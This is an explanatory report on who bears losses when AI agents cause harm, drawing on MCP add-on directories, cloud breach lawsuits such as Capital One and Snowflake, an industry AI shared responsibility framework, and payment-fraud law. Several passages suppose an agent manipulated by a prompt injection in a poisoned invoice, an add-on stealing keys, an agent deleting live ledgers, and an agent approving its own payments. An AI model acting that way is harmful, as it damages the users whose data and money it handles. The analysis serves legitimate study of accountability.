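ITPro reports that Anthropic responded by updating its security policy to urge caution with local connections and stress the developer's responsibility for securing code. A developer who ignores that warning looks more careless, but Anthropic would also find it harder to say that it didn't foresee the misuse.

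Responsibility for MCP is divided. The standard now belongs to an industry foundation, but Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic still maintains the kits. According to the security firm Cantina, the project's guidance treats setting up a local tool as a risk that calls for the user's consent, clear information and a sandbox. But the project's security group leaves step-by-step advice on securing each product to that product's documentation, as Model Context Protocol explains. The project also labels its example servers as educational and does not accept vulnerability reports about them, though a hurried developer may well copy one into a real product. The bookkeeper uses the finished product and probably doesn't know that any of this advice exists. Whether the maker of a component should pay when the product around it fails is a separate question of product liability law.

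### Add-on directories

A directory lists add-ons that users can connect to an agent, much as an app store lists apps. For someone who can't read code, a listing may be the only sign that an add-on is safe. How reliable that sign is depends on what the directory's operator checked.

Anthropic reviews connectors before listing them in its directory but doesn't audit their security, so a listed connector may contain unsafe code. Users can also find it hard to tell which connectors they have. Anthropic warns that a project's settings file doesn't show every MCP server a session can load, because plug-ins and other settings can add more. A company can centrally restrict which servers its users can load.

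Many directories check less. OX submitted a test add-on to 11 of them. According to bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the add-on was harmless, nine directories published it without review, and GitHub's rejected it. One test per directory can't show how many malicious add-ons they contain, but the results suggest that an attacker could easily have listed one in most of them, as attackers did with the fake trading tools on OpenClaw's ClawHub.

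Even a thorough review can go out of date, because the author may add harmful code in the next version. An add-on that runs on the author's own server can change without the user installing anything. The signed declarations that OX proposed would help investigators find the author, but a verified developer can still write bad code or lose control of their account.

Suppose the bookkeeping practice installs an add-on for matching invoices to payments, and the add-on steals a key and causes a $20,000 loss. A court might put 70 per cent of the blame on the add-on's author, who acted deliberately, 20 per cent on the directory for publishing it unchecked and 10 per cent on the practice for using a master key. If the author has vanished, the result depends on how the law treats the author's share. Under joint and several liability, the practice could collect $18,000 from the directory, unless the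 directory's terms cap its liability. If each party owes only its own share, the practice collects $4,000 and bears the other $16,000.

Those percentages would change with what the directory's operator promised and knew. Labelling add-ons "verified" encourages users to rely on the operator's checks, and an operator that keeps an add-on listed after complaints has less excuse than one that removes it within an hour. The practice would deserve more of the blame if it had ignored a specific warning, and less if the add-on had looked the same as legitimate ones.

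If directories had to pay for the harm caused by every bad add-on, the volunteers who run some of them could close them or list only add-ons from large companies. A duty to act quickly on complaints would be easier to meet than a duty to audit every add-on. A directory that records installations could also warn all affected users at once, which no individual user could do.

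## Cloud shared responsibility and the breach suits that tested it

Cloud companies were dividing security work with their customers long before anyone sold AI agents. A business that rents computing power or storage gives up control of the machines but not of what it puts on them, and carelessness by either the vendor or the customer can expose the data. Cloud vendors therefore publish a division of security tasks between themselves and their customers, known as the shared responsibility model. Agent developers follow the same pattern when they make the user responsible for the host, the machine the agent runs on. After several large cloud breaches, people sued both the vendor and its customers, so judges had to consider how far such a division protects either of them.

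### Amazon's division

Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, hardware, networks and the software that splits one physical machine into many virtual ones. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever it runs or stores there.

The customer's share of the security work depends on the product. EC2 customers rent nearly bare virtual servers, so they update the operating system and applications and set the firewall themselves. With S3, a storage service, AWS runs the operating system, but customers still classify their data, choose among encryption options and decide who can access what. With finished online software, such as an accounting package, the vendor usually writes and updates the application as well.

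| Task | Rented server (EC2) | Storage service (S3) | Finished online software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, hardware and physical network | AWS | AWS | Vendor |
| Operating-system updates | Customer | AWS | Vendor |
| Application or storage software | Customer | AWS | Vendor |
| Deciding who has access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| The data itself | Customer | Customer | Customer |

The customer therefore decides who has access, no matter how much else the vendor takes over. AWS also lists tasks that both sides perform, such as installing security updates and training staff, but the two are not jointly responsible for any of them. AWS updates its infrastructure and trains its own employees, and the customer does the same for its own systems and people.

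The shared responsibility model divides security tasks between the cloud provider and the customer, but their contract determines who pays for losses when one of them fails at a task. AWS's customer agreement caps its liability at about a year's fees for the service concerned, so a customer that has done all its own tasks may still recover very little if AWS fails at one of its tasks. The people whose records the customer stores have not agreed to either the model or the contract.

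The bookkeeping practice's storage account belongs in the last column of the table. If a thief steals an employee's password and downloads the payroll folder, the practice has failed to control access, which was its responsibility. But the storage vendor could have required a second login step for everyone. The vendor chooses which safeguards are compulsory when it designs the product, and the table has no row for that decision.

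### Capital One

In March 2019 an intruder, Paige Thompson, copied the records of about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards, from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. The bank had misconfigured a firewall in front of one of its applications. Thompson used the firewall to request temporary credentials from an internal AWS service that supplies them to rented servers. Those credentials gave her access to more than 700 folders of data, far more than the firewall needed.

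Under AWS's shared responsibility model, the bank was responsible for both the firewall settings and the excessive permissions. US Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that AWS was also at fault because it had left its credential service open to a well-known kind of attack that competitors guarded against. Amazon rejected this argument. In November 2019 it released a version of the service that made such attacks much harder, but customers had to choose to require it.

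The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. It found that the bank had not properly assessed the risks before moving to the cloud and had been slow to correct weaknesses. A bank's regulator still holds it responsible for managing the risk when AWS runs its computers.

Capital One's customers sued both the bank and Amazon. In September 2020 a federal judge in Virginia allowed negligence claims against both to go forward. Capital One later agreed to pay $190 million in a settlement that also ended the claims against Amazon, so no court decided whether Amazon had been negligent. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The settlement came to less than $2 per affected American before legal fees, although people who filed claims could receive more because most people do not file.

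### Stolen passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake stores and analyses data for large organisations. Between about April and June 2024, an attacker used stolen passwords to log in to Snowflake customers' accounts. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that malicious software had stolen the passwords from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases years earlier. The attacker needed only a password because the affected accounts did not require two-step login.

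Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) gives 165 as the minimum number of organisations that lost data, while its *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims* (2025) quotes the complaint's "as many as" 165. The second is closer to what Mandiant reported, because the notified organisations had not necessarily lost data. Ticketmaster alone lost 560 million customer records, including contact information and order details.

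Snowflake said that nobody had broken into its platform and that the attacker had used valid passwords on accounts whose owners had not turned on multi-factor authentication, which was available to them. Mandiant's findings support this account. It found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems, and it blamed the missing multi-factor authentication, old passwords that nobody had changed and the lack of limits on where users could connect from. Under a cloud-style division of responsibility, the customer is responsible for all three.

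Snowflake could also point out that fewer than 2 per cent of its nearly 10,000 customers received a notice, but the figure doesn't show that the other 98 per cent had protected themselves, because an account without two-step login is safe until somebody steals its password.

The plaintiffs argued that Snowflake should have required two-step login. The way the product worked at the time strengthens their argument. Each user had to enrol individually, and Snowflake did not give administrators a policy to make two-step login compulsory for everyone on an account until July 2024, after the thefts. A company with 500 Snowflake users could tell them all to enrol, but any user who didn't would leave a way in for attackers.

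Requiring two-step login for everything that logs in would have caused some difficulty, because many of the logins to a service like Snowflake come from programs that fetch data overnight, and a program can't tap a button on a phone. Snowflake therefore set different rules for people and programs. In September 2024 it announced that new accounts would require two-step login for human users by default, starting in October. That December it announced a plan to end password-only logins on existing accounts in stages, with programs moving to digital keys or similar methods.

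The change is good evidence that Snowflake could make the safeguard compulsory, but the plaintiffs may have trouble using it in court. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent. A judge may admit it for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that it was. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that a repair will look like an admission of fault. In federal court, it would also cover an agent developer that tightened its default settings after an accident, or a host like Railway that extended an undo period.

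### Why the panel put the suits together

People whose data had been stolen sued in many courts. When federal suits in different districts raise the same factual questions, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation can send them to one court for the stages before trial. Its October 2024 *Transfer Order* sent 45 suits from eight districts to Judge Brian Morris in Montana, where Snowflake has its main executive office. The panel knew of 34 more suits that might follow.

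Snowflake opposed the move, arguing that there had been several distinct breaches involving each customer's own login credentials, so issues specific to each customer would outweigh any common ones. This was a version of its main defence, because separate breaches through different customers' passwords look like lapses by those customers.

The panel was not persuaded. It found that every suit raised the question of whether weaknesses in Snowflake's security practices, such as its policies on two-step login, had contributed to the breach. It also cited the common allegation that Snowflake worked under a "shared responsibility" model and was "jointly responsible with its corporate clients" for protecting the data. The panel said one court should examine the unresolved questions of how far that responsibility extended and how Snowflake had carried it out.

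On Amazon's page, shared responsibility means that some tasks belong to the customer. The Snowflake plaintiffs used the same phrase to argue that the company is responsible for the whole result alongside its customers. If a court accepted that reading, a vendor would take on more responsibility by publishing a shared responsibility model. A court could also decide that the phrase only describes how the work is organised, and base any duty on something else.

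The defendants disagreed about whether to support a joint proceeding that included Snowflake. AT&T, Cricket Wireless, LendingTree and Neiman Marcus supported it. They had a clear reason to, because a company accused of neglecting an optional setting is better off if the same judge also examines why the vendor made it optional. Advance Auto Parts, which already had many of the suits against it together in North Carolina, sided with Snowflake. Ticketmaster took no position.

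The panel decided only where the suits would be heard. It described the plaintiffs' allegations but did not rule on whether they were true.

### The rulings of October 2025

A year later, Judge Morris ruled on the defendants' attempts to end the suits early. Mealey's, a litigation news service, lists three separate rulings on claims by consumers, financial institutions and people connected with the Los Angeles school district.

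Snowflake and its customers Ticketmaster and LendingTree all remained in the consumers' litigation, which includes negligence claims (Grande, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, 2025). The judge also allowed claims under California's privacy statute and the consumer protection statutes of Montana and Massachusetts (MLex, *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward*, 2025). The next day, parents and students from Los Angeles won a similar ruling on their negligence and consumer protection claims (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). The attempt to dismiss the financial institutions' claims largely failed too. Banks that sue over data breaches typically want to recover the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraud, which payment law may have required them to bear.

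To stay in federal court, the consumers first had to show standing, meaning a real injury that is traceable to the defendant and that a court can remedy. Ticketmaster argued that they had suffered no such injury. According to MLex's *Ticketmaster, Live Nation seek dismissal of US suit over Snowflake data breach* (2025), Ticketmaster described the exposed information as names, phone numbers and addresses, and said it had not stored cards' verification codes on Snowflake. The judge found that the consumers had done enough to show standing. Many people hurt by an agent's leak would face the same argument. The waiter whose bank details became public may not lose money for years, if ever, and would still need to persuade a court that the exposure was an injury.

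The negligence claims also depend on whether Snowflake owed the plaintiffs a duty of care. That is difficult to show because they were customers of Ticketmaster or pupils in Los Angeles, and many had probably never heard of Snowflake. A company does not normally owe a duty to everyone its product might affect, so the plaintiffs have to show something more, such as Snowflake's control over data that they could not protect themselves.

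The plaintiffs suing Snowflake have a stronger argument on causation than many data-breach plaintiffs. They told the court that two-step login would have prevented the breach, and since the attacker relied on stolen passwords, requiring it would probably have kept the attacker out of most of the accounts. Snowflake can answer that its customers caused the loss by leaving two-step login off, but an event can have more than one legal cause, and the customers' failure to turn it on doesn't rule out Snowflake's failure to require it. Nor does the thief's crime necessarily break the chain of causation, because login systems exist to prevent such theft.

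None of these rulings finds Snowflake or its customers liable. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The plaintiffs then have to prove those facts. Snowflake could still win if, for instance, the evidence showed that customers had understood the risk and refused the safeguard, or if a court decided that Snowflake owed the plaintiffs no duty after all. But if a claim survives, the plaintiffs can obtain the company's internal documents and question its witnesses, which makes the case more expensive to defend and often leads to a settlement.

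On a separate point, the court refused to enforce a clause in LendingTree's terms of use that required customers to bring disputes individually to a private arbitrator, because LendingTree had not given the plaintiffs sufficient notice of it. Agent developers' terms also depend on valid acceptance, so a liability cap behind a link that users had no good reason to notice could fail in the same way. Vendors can avoid this problem by making users tick a box to accept the terms.

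### Who has paid

Snowflake's customers were the first to settle. Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025) reports that Judge Morris gave final approval in October 2025 to payments of $10 million by Advance Auto and $3.5 million by Neiman Marcus. The suits accused both companies of negligently failing to protect people's information.

Two months later the same plaintiffs gave up their claims against Snowflake. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) dismissed the claims and barred the plaintiffs from suing Snowflake over them again. The court's summary page for the case, *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*, lists a matching order for the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs on the same day.

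The Advance Auto order calls these claims "released", which suggests that Advance Auto's settlement also covered Snowflake. The order records no payment by Snowflake. Snowflake may have contributed privately, and Advance Auto may be able to pursue it for a share, subject to any limits in their contract. On the public record, the business user paid, and the cloud vendor left this part of the case without any ruling on its fault. Capital One's earlier settlement had the same result for Amazon.

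A cloud customer has good reasons to settle first. It dealt directly with the people who are suing, it chose what data to store and it wants to keep their business. The vendor can wait to see whether its own duty ever has to be decided. That may help explain why vendors' publications emphasise the customer's tasks, since a party with an obvious task is an easier target for a lawsuit.

AT&T agreed in 2025 to pay $177 million over two breaches, including $28 million for the one at Snowflake. The stolen data was mainly records of the numbers customers had called and texted. In its *Order Denying Remand* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to send the case of a plaintiff named Wang back to its original court. Wang had complained that the pending settlement devalued his claims and that the Montana court had stayed proceedings against AT&T for a year. Another plaintiff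 had opted out of the settlement and argued that his suit concerned AT&T alone. The panel rejected that argument in its *Transfer Order* (2026) and sent his case to Montana too.

These sums are small when spread over everyone affected. Advance Auto told regulators that the breach involved about 2.3 million people, so $10 million is a little over $4 each before legal fees. AT&T's $28 million, divided among roughly 110 million customers, is about 25 cents each. Many of those people may never suffer a measurable loss. If someone does, such as when a criminal takes out a loan in their name, their share of a class settlement will probably cover only part of it unless the settlement sets aside more for documented losses. Much of the remaining risk in these breaches therefore stayed with people who had no say in the security decisions.

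### When the flaw is in the vendor's software

Accellion sold the File Transfer Appliance, a program organisations used to send large or sensitive files. In February 2021, people whose personal information had passed through it sued the company over alleged security flaws in the program. Most of them had dealt with Accellion's customers and not with Accellion, so the central question was whether Accellion owed them a duty of care.

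In January 2024 a federal court in California dismissed most of the eleven counts against Accellion, leaving only negligence and a claim under a Washington State consumer statute. The plaintiffs added detail to their complaint, and Accellion again asked the court to dismiss the negligence claim. It argued that it had no "special relationship" with them, meaning a connection close enough to create a duty to protect them.

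Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024) summarises how the court used four factors from California law to assess whether Accellion owed the plaintiffs a duty. The court let the claim go forward because it found that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged all four: they had depended on Accellion to keep their information secure; Accellion controlled its program; the duty would extend only to a limited group, the people whose data went through the program, even if nobody could yet name them all; and Accellion had profited from supplying the program.

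On dependence, the court distinguished the case from other data-breach suits because these plaintiffs could "not have protected themselves through their own vigilance". The waiter in the bookkeeping example could make the same argument, because he or she didn't choose the agent, set its permissions or see an approval prompt. The agent developer also earns money from a product that handles other people's records.

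The waiter would find it harder to establish control. If the payroll folder leaked because a sandbox failed to block a connection, the developer controlled the faulty part, much as Accellion did. If it leaked because the bookkeeper had turned the sandbox off, the developer would argue that control had passed to the user. A volunteer project such as OpenClaw could also deny any commercial gain. The ruling gives the waiter a useful argument, but it applies one state's law to one complaint and doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

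The MOVEit litigation concerns whether customers are also at fault when the vendor's code contains the flaw. In May 2023 the criminal group Clop exploited a previously unknown weakness in MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program made by Progress Software, and stole data from more than 2,000 organisations. Grande (2025), in *MOVEit Data Breach MDL Advances With Slimmed Frame*, reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed some claims but allowed negligence and several other claims to proceed against Progress and four groups of companies that used the program, which the court had picked as test cases.

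The customers could not have repaired a flaw that nobody had told them about, but they did decide how much information to keep on the server, how long to keep it and whether to encrypt it separately. Such decisions can determine whether an attack exposes one month's records or ten years' worth. Similarly, the bookkeeping practice can't fix an agent's sandbox if it fails, but it can keep old payroll files where the agent can't reach them.

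| Breach | How the intruder got in | Whose task in a cloud-style division | Claims against the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Misconfigured firewall and broad permissions | Customer | Negligence survived, then the bank's settlement ended the case |
| Snowflake | Stolen passwords without two-step login | Customer, but Snowflake kept the safeguard optional | Negligence survived, and two groups of plaintiffs later dropped their claims |
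| Accellion | Alleged flaws in the program | Vendor | Negligence survived |
| MOVEit | Unknown flaw in the program | Vendor | Negligence survived, as did claims against customers |

In all four cases a court let negligence claims against the vendor past the first stage, including the two in which the failed task belonged to the customer. Customers also faced claims in three of the four. A published division of tasks evidently does not release a company at the outset from claims by people who never agreed to it. But these are well-known cases chosen because the vendor was a defendant, so they are weak evidence of how often such claims succeed. The Accellion court had to distinguish earlier suits in which data-breach victims had lost on this point.

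The table also leaves open how much a published division of responsibility would matter at trial. A jury could take it as evidence of what each party reasonably expected the other to do. Snowflake could use it to increase its customers' share of the blame under comparative fault, even if Snowflake cannot avoid blame altogether that way.

### Writing a shared responsibility model for AI

Cloud vendors have begun to extend shared responsibility to AI. Microsoft published a version with three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and how people use the application. As with Amazon's cloud services, the customer has more to do when it builds its own application than when it buys a finished assistant.

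The AI Shared Responsibility Framework (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026) has five layers and assigns exactly one responsible party to each component. The coalition is an industry project whose contributors include Cisco, IBM, Meta and Anthropic.

| Layer | What its owner looks after |
|---|---|
| Business and usage | Legal compliance and decisions about how the organisation uses AI |
| Information | Training data, what agents may read, and staff use of unapproved tools |
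| Application | Input checks, access controls and safety systems in the product |
| Platform | The services that host the model, and the login and permission tools customers build on |
| Model provider | Known weaknesses of the model, records of its training data and a way to report flaws |

The last layer is new. Earlier divisions of cloud responsibility did not include a company that supplies a model for other companies' products, so no one was clearly responsible for documenting how easily an attacker could manipulate the model.

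The coalition works through an attack in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's defences and exposes personal information from a database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting that susceptibility, and the platform provider is responsible for protections in the infrastructure. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and data controls that should have stopped the leak, and the organisation using the chatbot for its rules on what the chatbot could read. In the case of the bookkeeper's poisoned invoice, this division would give tasks to the model developer, the agent developer and the practice. The storage company would probably be responsible for the permissions its keys offer.

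Giving each component one owner is useful for repairs, because each company knows which part to fix. It is less useful for dividing the loss, because several parties can be responsible for the same accident. In the coalition's own example, four parties' controls could all have failed together, and the published summary gives no method for weighing those failures. If the leak cost the practice $20,000, the parties would know what each should have done but could still disagree about how much each should pay.

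For agents, the coalition adds a scale of autonomy that runs from systems that only provide information to ones that make decisions across several areas without human oversight. As autonomy rises, the coalition shifts responsibility from end users to application developers and the providers of agent platforms. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms do nearly the opposite, leaving users responsible for what an agent does. Anthropic contributed to the framework, but the coalition says the framework doesn't necessarily represent every member's views, and contributors don't have to change their contracts to match it.

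The coalition expects contracts to do that. It says organisations that use highly autonomous agents need clauses on accountability, documented ways to intervene and evidence that they have carried out their tasks. The eight-person practice can't negotiate such clauses, so for now the framework would help it mainly as a checklist, or as evidence of good practice if it sued.

### A server does not choose its own actions

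The cloud model depends on being able to trace a failure to either the provider or the customer. Capital One's firewall had the wrong settings, and an auditor who examined them before the breach could have found the mistake. The customer controls its settings, which stay as the customer left them, and the server does only what the customer's programs instruct it to do. It is therefore fair to hold the customer responsible for failures in the part of the system it controls.

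Agents break the cloud's shared responsibility arrangement. Suppose two bookkeeping practices install the same agent, give it identical keys and ask it to clear out old duplicates. In one practice the agent deletes real duplicates, and in the other it deletes the live ledgers. An auditor would find no difference in their settings. The outcomes differ because the model interpreted an ambiguous request differently, and the model is the vendor's product, even though it was working on the customer's files with the customer's credentials.

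Under the cloud model, the deletion happened in the part of the system that the customer is responsible for. A vendor could therefore argue that the practice must answer for it, just as AWS's customers answer for their own applications. But an AWS customer wrote or chose its application and can test that the same input gives the same result. The practice cannot test the agent's judgement this way, and the model developer can change that judgement overnight with an update. The practice would be answering for decisions that another company's product makes and that only that company can improve.

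Cloud services already make some choices for their customers, such as which machine runs a program or when to add more machines. Vendors can point this out in reply, but those choices affect how the service carries out an instruction and seldom what the instruction means. If a storage service decided which of a customer's files were worth keeping, few people would call a wrong deletion the customer's configuration error.

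The reply is stronger when the customer chose to hand over the decision. The practice could have listed the folders it wanted cleared instead of leaving "old" undefined, and used a key without permission to delete. Those precautions fit the cloud model well because they are fixed settings with an obvious owner, as are a sandbox, a backup schedule and an undo period. For all of these, a list like the coalition's could prevent the common accident in which each company assumes another has done the job.

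Responsibility for the model's choice of action is harder to assign, and a scale of autonomy solves only part of the problem. In the cloud, the division of responsibility changes when a customer buys a different service, usually with a new set of documents. A Claude Code user can switch from manual approval to auto mode mid-task, and Anthropic made the same switch for many users when it changed the starting mode. Under the coalition's principle, either change should shift some responsibility towards the developer. But the contract stays the same in both cases, and a user who never changed a setting may not know that anything has changed.

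## How payment law divides fraud losses

Payment law is clearer than a cloud vendor's list of security tasks about who pays when someone neglects a precaution. Legislators and regulators have written rules for losses from bank account theft, which has long happened in ways that either the bank or its customer could have prevented. The rules for US businesses, US consumers and UK scam victims differ most in how much the customer's carelessness matters.

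### Business accounts in the United States

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for the states, governs wire transfers and other electronic payments by businesses. All 50 states have adopted it in nearly identical form, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide by the law firm Goodwin. Under Article 4A, the bank normally bears the loss from a payment that its customer didn't authorise.

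The bank can shift the loss to the customer in two ways. It can show that the customer authorised the payment or is bound by it under the law of agency, which determines when one person's acts bind another. Otherwise it can rely on a security procedure agreed with the customer, such as a password check. Under the current wording of Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, a payment that passes the procedure counts as the customer's own, "whether or not authorized", if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank, acting in good faith, followed it and any recorded instructions from the customer.

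A judge decides whether a bank's procedures are commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, the size, type and frequency of the customer's usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. Banks have to offer reasonable procedures because they generally choose which ones are available and can best judge how well they work. But they don't have to offer the best procedure on the market.

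Two federal appeals courts applied these rules to similar thefts and reached opposite results. In May 2009, thieves made six withdrawals totalling $588,851 from the account of Patco, a small building company in Maine. Its bank, Ocean Bank, blocked or recovered some of the money, leaving a loss of $345,444.

In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (First Circuit, 2012), the bank's software scored each payment for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's usual payments scored between 10 and 214, and the first fraudulent one scored 790. It came from an unfamiliar computer and went to people Patco had never paid. Nobody at the bank reviewed the score or called Patco.

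A high score did trigger challenge questions, but a year earlier the bank had lowered the payment threshold for those questions from $100,000 to $1. Patco's staff then had to answer them for every payment, which gave keystroke-recording malware many more chances to capture the answers. A suspicious payment also faced the same check as an ordinary one. An agent that asks for approval of everything has a similar weakness, though the problem there is user fatigue.

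The First Circuit held that these failures, taken together, made the bank's procedure commercially unreasonable. Other banks using the same software reviewed suspicious payments or had another safeguard. The court overturned the earlier ruling for the bank but did not order the bank to pay. It left open what duties a customer has when the bank's procedure is inadequate, and suggested that the two sides consider settling.

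Ocean Bank's contract limited its liability to cases of gross negligence and to six months of fees. These limits resemble the caps in agent developers' terms. Article 4A generally bars a bank and its customer from changing the statute's division of losses by contract, but that protection doesn't cover a business's contract with an agent developer.

Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers, lost $440,000 in March 2010. A thief used a virus to steal an employee's login and imitate the employee's computer, then sent the money to Cyprus. The bank, BancorpSouth, had offered "dual control", which required a second employee with a separate login to approve each payment, but Choice had signed a waiver declining it. Four months before the theft, Choice asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank said it couldn't and recommended dual control again, but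 Choice refused because one person was often alone in the office.

In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit left the whole loss with Choice, an escrow company that banked with BancorpSouth. Dual control, which requires one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, would have made the theft much harder. The court thought Choice could have used it without great difficulty, since one employee could enter a payment in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. The court also rejected the argument that a person at the bank should have reviewed every payment. The payment's memo line, "invoice:equipment", was odd for an escrow company, but the bank had about 400,000 customers and its staff could not be expected to know each one's business. The court also revived the bank's claim against Choice for its legal fees under an indemnity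 in their contract.

Ocean Bank ignored a specific warning, whereas Choice received one and declined a workable safeguard in writing. A safeguard like dual control must also stay independent of what it checks. If the bookkeeping practice adopted dual control but gave one agent both employees' logins, the agent could approve its own payments.

Article 4A has no comparative fault, so either the bank or the customer normally bears the whole loss. Its drafters wanted both sides to be able to predict their risks and insure against them. But a bank whose procedure is barely adequate may pay nothing, even when a modest improvement would have stopped the theft.

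A customer can still avoid a loss that the bank has shifted to it by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff or with information from a source the customer controlled. This rule applies whether or not the customer was at fault for the information getting out. If a thief takes the practice's bank login from the computer where its agent runs, the practice probably can't avoid the loss this way, however carefully it secured the machine.

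### Consumer accounts in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, explains its limits on what a customer can lose:

| When the consumer reports a lost or stolen card or login | Most the consumer can owe |
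|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of it | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | The limits above, plus every unauthorised transfer made after the 60 days and before the report |

Suppose a consumer's card is stolen on Monday, and they notice that day but don't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. The consumer owes $50 of the first amount and $450 of the second, or $500 in total. If the thief had taken $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer would owe $150.

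A consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. The bank cannot raise them by contract either. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that if state law or the contract sets a lower limit, the lower one applies. The bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

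The consumer's share therefore depends on how promptly they report the problem, which most people can do without understanding security. A leaked login that could cost the bookkeeping practice $2,000 under Article 4A might cost a consumer only $50. But the limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, so they usually don't help someone a fraudster has persuaded to send the money.

### The UK's reimbursement rule

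In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, a fraudster deceives someone into making a bank transfer, for example by sending an invoice that appears to come from their builder. UK banks used to refund some victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, reimbursement has been compulsory for eligible victims, and the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it split the cost equally (Payment Systems Regulator, *Publication of 2024 APP scams data*, 2025). The split gives the receiving firm a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use to collect money, because the victim's bank can't inspect those accounts and the receiving firm now shares the loss.

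Firms can deduct an excess of up to £100 and do not have to reimburse more than £85,000, though Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025) notes that they may choose to pay more. They can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, which means much more than an ordinary lapse in attention. Vulnerable customers get extra protection. The rule covers individuals, small businesses and small charities, but only for transfers within the UK.

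In the first 18 months, firms returned £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). That percentage leaves out claims that firms rejected or found to be outside the rule. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified.

An independent review by Frontier Economics found a lower reimbursement rate. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 54 to 65 per cent, and that some losses are still not reimbursed because they fall outside the rule or exceed its limits. The review also found that losses to these scams fell by about 21 per cent, or £73 million a year. The regulator plans to consult on changes in December 2026.

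### Does reimbursement make customers careless?

People who expect a refund have less reason to check whom they are paying. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is the main objection to rules that protect careless customers. The UK regulator says it has seen no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious, and points out that firms rejected only 3 per cent of claims because the customer hadn't taken enough care.

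This rejection rate is weak evidence about whether customers have become less careful. Someone who has stopped phoning their builder before paying an invoice is less careful than before, but probably not grossly negligent. A bank would reimburse that person, so the change would not appear in the rate.

The number of claims also doesn't show whether customers became careless. Vixio's *UK's Payment Systems Regulator Hails Promising Start* reports about 46,000 claims in the first three months, compared with an earlier quarterly average of 56,000. In *One year on*, the Payment Systems Regulator took lower claim volumes as a sign that firms were stopping more fraud. But claims rose during the first 13 months before levelling off, and reached 86,500 in the first quarter of 2026. The early count was lower partly because it excluded scams from before the rule began, and claims may have risen since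 because more people know that they can claim.

The fall in losses is more informative. Customers may have become somewhat less careful, but if so, better prevention by firms or other changes more than offset the effect. The UK rule also made a fairly small change to incentives, since victims were already getting back 54 per cent of their money before it. The UK experience therefore can't show what would happen if a country moved from no reimbursement to full reimbursement. Even now, UK customers risk losing the excess, any amount above the limit and, if they were grossly negligent, everything.

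### When an agent makes the payment

Suppose a consumer gives an agent access to their bank account and asks it to buy a laptop for no more than $2,000. The agent might buy the wrong model from a genuine shop, or a fake shop might trick it into paying for a laptop that doesn't exist. In both cases the consumer gave the agent access but didn't want the purchase it made.

Regulation E protects the consumer only if the transfer was unauthorised. Under the definition reproduced by Lexaris, someone other than the consumer must have started the transfer without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave an access device to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB says an access device can be a card, a code or any other means of reaching the account, so it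 could include a saved login.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exclusion to family members and co-workers. If you lend your card to your brother for groceries and he buys a television, you owe the full amount. Goodwin considers it equally clear that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is generally responsible to the bank for what follows. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that consumers may lose their protection, but treats it as unresolved whether giving an agent access triggers the exclusion.

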